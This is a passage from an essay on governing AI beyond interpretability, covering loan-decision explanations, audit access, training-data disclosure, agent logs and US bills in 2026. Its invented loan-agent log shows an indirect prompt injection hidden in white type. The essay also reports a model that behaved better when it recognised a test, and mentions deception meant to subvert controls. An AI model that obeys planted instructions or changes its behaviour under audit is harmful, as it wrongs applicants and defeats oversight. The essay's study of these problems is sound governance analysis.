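For a points formula like the one in the phone example, interpretability research adds nothing, because the formula is already a complete mechanistic account. For a neural network, the American duty seems the easiest to meet with current tools. A lender has to find the few factors that counted most, and a method like relevance patching can do this without working out any circuits. However, relevance patching did poorly in *Pando* on rules that used four facts, which is as many as an American lender would normally list.

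This bears on Amodei's claim that interpretability could let mortgage lenders use models that nobody can currently explain. Selbst and Barocas partly support him, since they think credit scoring has stayed fairly simple probably because lenders have to give reasons. But a lender that understood its network perfectly would still have to explain a refusal in a few lines. If the refusal depended on fifty interacting factors, a list of four would misdescribe it, even if the lender understood all fifty.

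A full mechanistic account would be most useful to the regulator or court that checks the explanation. The judgment rules out sending CK every step of a calculation, but an authority that receives a company's trade secrets has the experts and time to study such an account. It could test whether the simple explanation matches what the model does, and whether a factor such as district is a proxy for something the law forbids using.

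In CK's own case, however, examining the model might not have explained why one result made her look creditworthy while another led to her being refused the contract. An expert could understand the formula behind the first result perfectly and still not know what the company had sent to the phone operator. The Court of Justice's remedy was to give her access to the profile the company had sent.

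## What governance needs besides a readable model

Explaining a decision to the person it affects, as the Court of Justice required in CK's case, is only one part of governing a model. Somebody also has to approve the system, monitor it in use, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and correct them.

### A loan agent from approval to repair

Suppose a large lender uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, to process loan applications. The agent reads each application and its attachments, looks up the applicant's credit file and proposes a decision, which an employee confirms. Suppose also that interpretability has succeeded, so the lender can trace and accurately describe every step of any forward pass.

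Whoever approves the agent has to know how often it will wrongly refuse people and whether these errors will affect some groups more than others. The mechanistic account would reveal a neuron that responds to the applicant's district, and it would help with unusual applications that nobody thought to test. It would not supply the error rates, which also depend on who applies and which of them would have repaid. Amsterdam's corrected model treated groups almost equally in a test but unequally in the pilot, for much the same reason. Somebody also has to judge how much harm is acceptable, which measurements cannot settle.

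Once the agent is running, a probe on its activations could raise an alarm when the model seems about to deceive someone. But if a factory closes and half the borrowers in a town lose their jobs, nothing inside the model changes. The lender would notice the effect on the agent's accuracy only by comparing its predictions with later repayments. The lender would also have to grant some loans against the agent's advice, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

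Suppose the agent refuses people because its credit database is out of date. The lender, the firm that connected the database and the company that trained the model may blame one another. The mechanistic account can show that the model processed the file correctly and that the file was wrong, but not who knew the database was old or who signed the contract assigning responsibility for updating it.

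Interpretability is more useful when the fault is inside the model. A developer who knows which neurons are responsible can suppress them and check what else changes. The developer also has to know what in the training produced the fault to keep it out of the next version, and the lender needs a list of past decisions to compensate the people affected.

| Task | Questions | Evidence that answers them | What a mechanistic account adds |
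|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a system | How often will it be wrong, and for whom? Is the target right? Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Trials with real outcomes, records of design choices, a public decision about risk | Behaviour on untested inputs, and signs of hidden aims or forbidden factors |
| Watching it in use | Does it still work? Has anyone misused it? | Outcomes, incident reports, logs | Alarms based on activations |
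| Contesting a decision | Which facts counted? Were they true? What would have changed the result? | The person's file, counterfactuals, training records | A check that the stated reasons are the real ones |
| Assigning responsibility | Who chose the data and the target, gave permission or ignored a warning? | Contracts, approvals, messages, logs | Whether the fault was in the model or around it |
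| Repairing a fault | Where is it? What caused it? Whom did it harm? | Training data and saved versions of the model, past decisions, new tests | Where the fault is, and sometimes a quick fix |

The main proposals for regulating AI would secure different parts of the third column.

### What auditors get to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access. Most recent audits of leading models had relied on black-box access, where auditors can only query the system and read its answers. White-box access lets auditors inspect the weights and activations, so they can interpret the model more thoroughly, mount stronger attacks on it and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers how people made and use the system, including the training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Casper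 and colleagues want audit reports to state which access the auditors had, because readers can't otherwise tell how much to trust an audit that found no problems.

The auditing game with the hidden aim supports them, since the only team that failed was the one that could only send messages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nevertheless argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs. Such access produces evidence about the system itself, works for any kind of model, and lets auditors easily repeat their queries. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That goes too far, given that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test.

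The two papers also define white-box access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the training procedure and source code, though usually not the data, while Casper and colleagues count all three as outside-the-box access. A company that advertises a white-box audit therefore may or may not have shown the auditors its training code.

The 2024 paper adds that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, so companies have an obvious reason to resist it. But answering the backward questions requires that ability, because an auditor who can rebuild a model can leave out part of the data and see what changes. No auditor could afford to do this with a large commercial model, so auditors would probably have to ask the company to run smaller experiments and then check them. They could also write tests for the company to run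 on its own records, as Lighthouse Reports did with Amsterdam, but they would have to trust the company's numbers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies. It also recommends assessing the whole organisation and keeping the assurance up to date, and it considers the risks of letting the audited company pay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a private auditing industry would have to start from scratch. With only about five leading companies to check, a government team might be faster and more independent. But the strength of a check before release depends on the agency that carries it out. A House draft of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates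 AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Miranda Bogen, who led responsible-AI strategy at Meta and now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raises a more basic objection, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she also co-wrote a paper warning of auditors falling under the influence of the companies they check, and of rules that shut out smaller competitors. Amsterdam could stop Smart Check because the officials who received the bad results had the power to act on them, which an outside auditor usually lacks.

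### Records of training data and design choices

Audits are brief and often happen years after someone chose the training data, so the European Union requires companies to document some of those choices. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

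Under the Commission's template, a company lists the main public and licensed datasets it trained on. For text it collected from the web, it lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken from each. It also has to disclose whether it trained on AI-generated text and, where it can, name the models that generated it. Somebody investigating the model that came to prefer owls would have needed this last disclosure.

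A training-data summary on this scale can't answer most questions about a single decision. It may show that a model learned from a certain forum, but not which posts influenced the decision, and a line about programming data could cover 6,000 examples of insecure code without mentioning them. Training-data attribution requires the examples themselves.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, goes further on design choices. Companies that sign its transparency chapter fill in a form that covers where the data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and why they made the main decisions about training. Inspecting the model's weights could not recover these choices or the reasons for them. Companies keep old versions of the form for ten years. They give most of the information to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and some of it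 to businesses that build on the model. The safety chapter covers the most capable models, which outside evaluators are normally expected to test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary covers the sources, whether the data include personal or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. Congress has also considered the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would set national requirements on how companies build, train and deploy foundation models. In *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, notes that information about training data is generally not available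 to the public.

Writing a summary costs little compared with training a model, provided the developer kept records at the time. The larger cost is commercial, because a detailed list helps competitors and people who want to sue over copyright. These summaries are also the company's own statements and can go out of date, as Amsterdam's public entry on Smart Check did, so somebody has to compare them with the system.

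### Logs of what an agent did

Many disputes about agents will concern what an agent did on a particular occasion, while documentation describes a model in general. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list missing audit trails and harm that nobody is liable for among the characteristic failures of agents. They define an agent partly as a system that people check on much less often than it acts.

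An invented log from the lender's agent illustrates what such a record can settle:

| Time | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Input: application form and a letter from the employer | What the agent had to work with |
| 10:02 | Tool call: credit file. Result: no missed payments | Whether the facts were right |
| 10:03 | Input: full text of the letter, with a line in white type telling AI systems to refuse | Where an unexpected instruction came from |
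| 10:03 | Tool call: put refusal in the queue | What the agent had permission to do |
| 10:41 | Approval: an employee confirms 60 refusals in 20 seconds | Whether a person really decided |

The hidden line is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that somebody plants in material the agent will read. Language models don't reliably separate their instructions from other text. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model.

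A mechanistic account could show that the white line, not the credit file, drove the refusal, even if the agent's written reasons mentioned only the applicant's income. It would not show that the employee spent a third of a second on each case. Syed and colleagues also mention approval fatigue, in which people who confirm a long series of proposals stop reading them, and a log makes that visible.

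The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. To trace a past forward pass, researchers have to run it again, which requires the exact text, the exact version of the model and any random choices made in the original run. If nobody saved these, even a perfect method can't trace the pass.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and the organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027. Six months of logs would cover the hidden instruction if the applicant complained quickly, but might be too short for a lending fault that becomes apparent only when borrowers default a year or two later.

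Storage costs money, but the bigger difficulty is probably privacy, because a full log of the agent's inputs contains everybody's financial information. Syed and colleagues would match the safeguards to the danger, with fewer for a scheduling assistant than for an agent in a hospital. They propose a six-phase process, from specification to monitoring, that names the evidence each phase should produce and sets a decision point before the next. Nobody has yet tested it in practice. Aviation has long used the underlying idea, since airliners carry recorders so that investigators can reconstruct a crash.

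### Agreed standards for interpretability evidence

If internal evidence is going to count in approvals or in court, officials need to know when to believe it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A later study found that both were partly right, but that their experiments had not been comparable. A regulator reviewing an application can't spend years on such a question, as the researchers who argued over the Clock and the Pizza could.

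Lan and colleagues warn that small choices in an experiment can change its result, and activation patching provides an example. Researchers run the model on an altered input, restore one part's original activation, and compute

score of the part = F(altered input, part restored) − F(altered input),

where F is some measure of the model's answer. Suppose that on the altered application a credit model scores "refuse" and "approve" at 0 each, so each has a probability of 50%. Restoring a part that responds to employment raises both scores to 2. Restoring a part that responds to district raises only "refuse", to 1. If F is the score for "refuse", employment gets 2 and district gets 1, so employment seems to matter twice as much. If F is the probability of refusing, employment gets nothing, because both options rose together. District gets 23 points, since the probability goes from 50% to

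e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 73%.

Both calculations are correct. A lender that chose its measure after seeing the results could make district look like the minor factor, so a standard might require lenders to choose the measure in advance or to report several.

The paper's guidelines are mostly practical in this way. Researchers should test their method on a random network to confirm that it finds nothing there, report failures as well as favourable examples, use several kinds of altered input, and confirm correlations by intervening in the model. Lan and colleagues also discuss checking that every part of a proposed circuit is needed by removing the parts one at a time and seeing whether the circuit does worse. This helps, but it would not have decided between the two identical copies in the small network that needed only one of them, because a circuit containing either copy alone would pass the check.

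Other fields have agreed on such rules. Biologists set minimum reporting requirements for a common kind of gene experiment in 2001, medicine has a framework called GRADE for rating the certainty of studies, and programmers have coding rules for software in cars and aircraft. For interpretability, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and develop guidelines from what they learn. The main drawback is that this takes researchers' time for work that rarely earns them a publication. Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct, and don't want anyone to rely on the system before people have tried and refined it.

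### American law in December 2026

The United States has no federal law governing the safety of the most advanced models. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump whose main measures include internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

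The government used its power anyway in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports.

Some states have binding rules. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from November 2026, reports that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut focuses on internal reporting and protecting whistleblowers, who may be the best source on responsibility.

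Several proposals would let officials see more:

| Proposal | Who examines the company | What they or officials would see |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the company | Models, which they test before the company uses or releases them |
| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Independent verifiers | Evidence for a government decision to approve or refuse each release |
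| FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026 | Private verifiers with a government licence | Verifiers: unredacted records and assessments, at any time. Officials: audit reports and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluators who register with the government | A report within 72 hours if they find an imminent danger |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | The Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights and design details, on request |

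The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released its text on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills now in Congress, and it has a Republican sponsor. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which deals with responsibility more directly than any access rule. They see its biggest weakness as the 18-month delay before most of it takes effect. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Jacobs describes the bill as a floor that states may build on. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the House draft from June would have overridden state laws for three years.

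The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, but its sponsor's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version gives the most detail about how private verification would work. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. Companies would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for defying an order. Critical incidents would include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Evidence from inside the model could be important in such cases, because a false statement may be an ordinary mistake rather than deception.

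But the verifier's main task is to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an account of the model's neurons is not enough to make that judgment. The bill defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds. Neither CK's phone contract nor Smart Check would come close to that threshold. Bogen similarly criticizes the industry's proposals, which mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights.

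On 30 November 2026, Amodei called for placing independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An employee can ask colleagues why they dropped a dataset or overrode a warning, so this access might reveal decisions that no one wrote down. The phrase does not specify which employee's access he means. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, and would require a court order to halt a model.

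The 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is the most explicit on questions about causes, because it names training data among the things officials could demand. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Passing any of these bills will be difficult. AP expects Democrats to have a new chance when they take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

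### Understanding the model or building institutions

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues instead that governance should start from the model, because auditors, certifiers, insurers and customers all need evidence about what causes its behaviour, and tests of its outputs can't provide it. The paper recommends that developers build models from separable parts with few connections, and attach "audit hooks" that write an unalterable log of each decision and the circuits behind it. An auditor could then confirm that a lender's model complies with discrimination law, and an insurer could base its price on how robust the safety-critical circuits are.

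Evidence of this kind would be hard for a company to invent, and it would improve on ordinary logs, which record what a model wrote but not what caused the output. Sengupta and colleagues admit that the tools, training and institutions to do this don't exist at the necessary scale, and that the design constraints make models somewhat less capable. They also worry about "explanation theater", in which an auditor accepts a convincing story about a model, but the story later fails under scrutiny.

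Two of their claims are too strong. The first is that checking whether circuits respond properly across demographic groups gives evidence of compliance with discrimination law. It gives some, but Amsterdam's model used the same curves for everybody and still made unequal mistakes. The second is that tracking provenance inside the model would satisfy the documentation rules of laws like the AI Act. By provenance they mean the history of the model's internal representations, but the Act also requires documentation of where the training data came from.

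Hyperdimensional makes a broader case for a breakthrough, comparing today's developers to the people who ran steam engines before the effort to understand those engines produced thermodynamics. If interpretability succeeded in the same way, many of the hardest problems in AI safety would be solved or much closer to it. The essay is cautious about whether this will happen. Its author wrote in 2024 that neural networks may never be perfectly explainable, and quotes Olah's remark that much of a network may be effectively unobservable "dark matter".

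The claim seems right for hidden aims, since a reliable reading of a model's intentions would be more useful than any amount of paperwork. But the history of the steam engine also shows that governments don't have to wait for a scientific explanation before they regulate. Congress ordered inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, more than a decade before Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson set out the laws of thermodynamics. The first inspections were weak, and Congress had to strengthen them in 1852 because boilers kept exploding.

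The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks governing has always involved relying on processes that nobody can fully survey. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), he uses "Humphreys opacity" for a process whose steps the responsible person can't survey in time, even though its inputs are known and its results are useful. A ruler can't be everywhere, so states create bureaucracies, but nobody can survey all the steps inside a bureaucracy either. States then hire specialists, audit the offices and give courts the authority to settle disputed facts. He thinks managing this kind of ignorance has been central to government since the eighteenth century.

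On this view, large language models therefore make an old problem worse rather than create a new kind of problem. Organisations use them to replace steps that people could follow, including steps meant to check other steps. Each step that people can no longer follow calls for more checking, but people with the skills to do it may become scarce as machines take over the work that would have taught them. Schliesser adds that the field's attention to human extinction hides these more ordinary difficulties.

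This is a good answer to the view that institutions can control a model only if they can read it, but a weaker answer to Amodei's worry. Auditors can manage an opaque tax office partly because clerks leave records, fear punishment and sometimes report one another. A model that recognises an audit and adjusts its behaviour undermines the usual methods, and tests of Sonnet 4.5 showed that examining a model's internals can help to detect this.

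Schliesser concedes that something is lost when nobody can see inside a model. People often learn from a disaster by tracing its cause. With a language model, they may establish that its output contributed to the disaster and still not be sure which instructions or internal states produced that output. Better interpretability would restore part of this ability to trace causes, which is probably the strongest reason to use it in ordinary regulation.

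Crash investigators have learned to act on incomplete answers. Schliesser quotes his teacher George Smith, a philosopher who also worked on turbine failures, as saying in effect that being unable to rule out a factor can be reason enough to guard against it. Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. This approach requires more precautions when records are poor, because people can rule out very little. The lender could use its log to stop its agent from obeying instructions in attached letters and leave everything else running. Without the log, it would also have to suspect the credit file, the model and the staff, and might have to switch the agent off.
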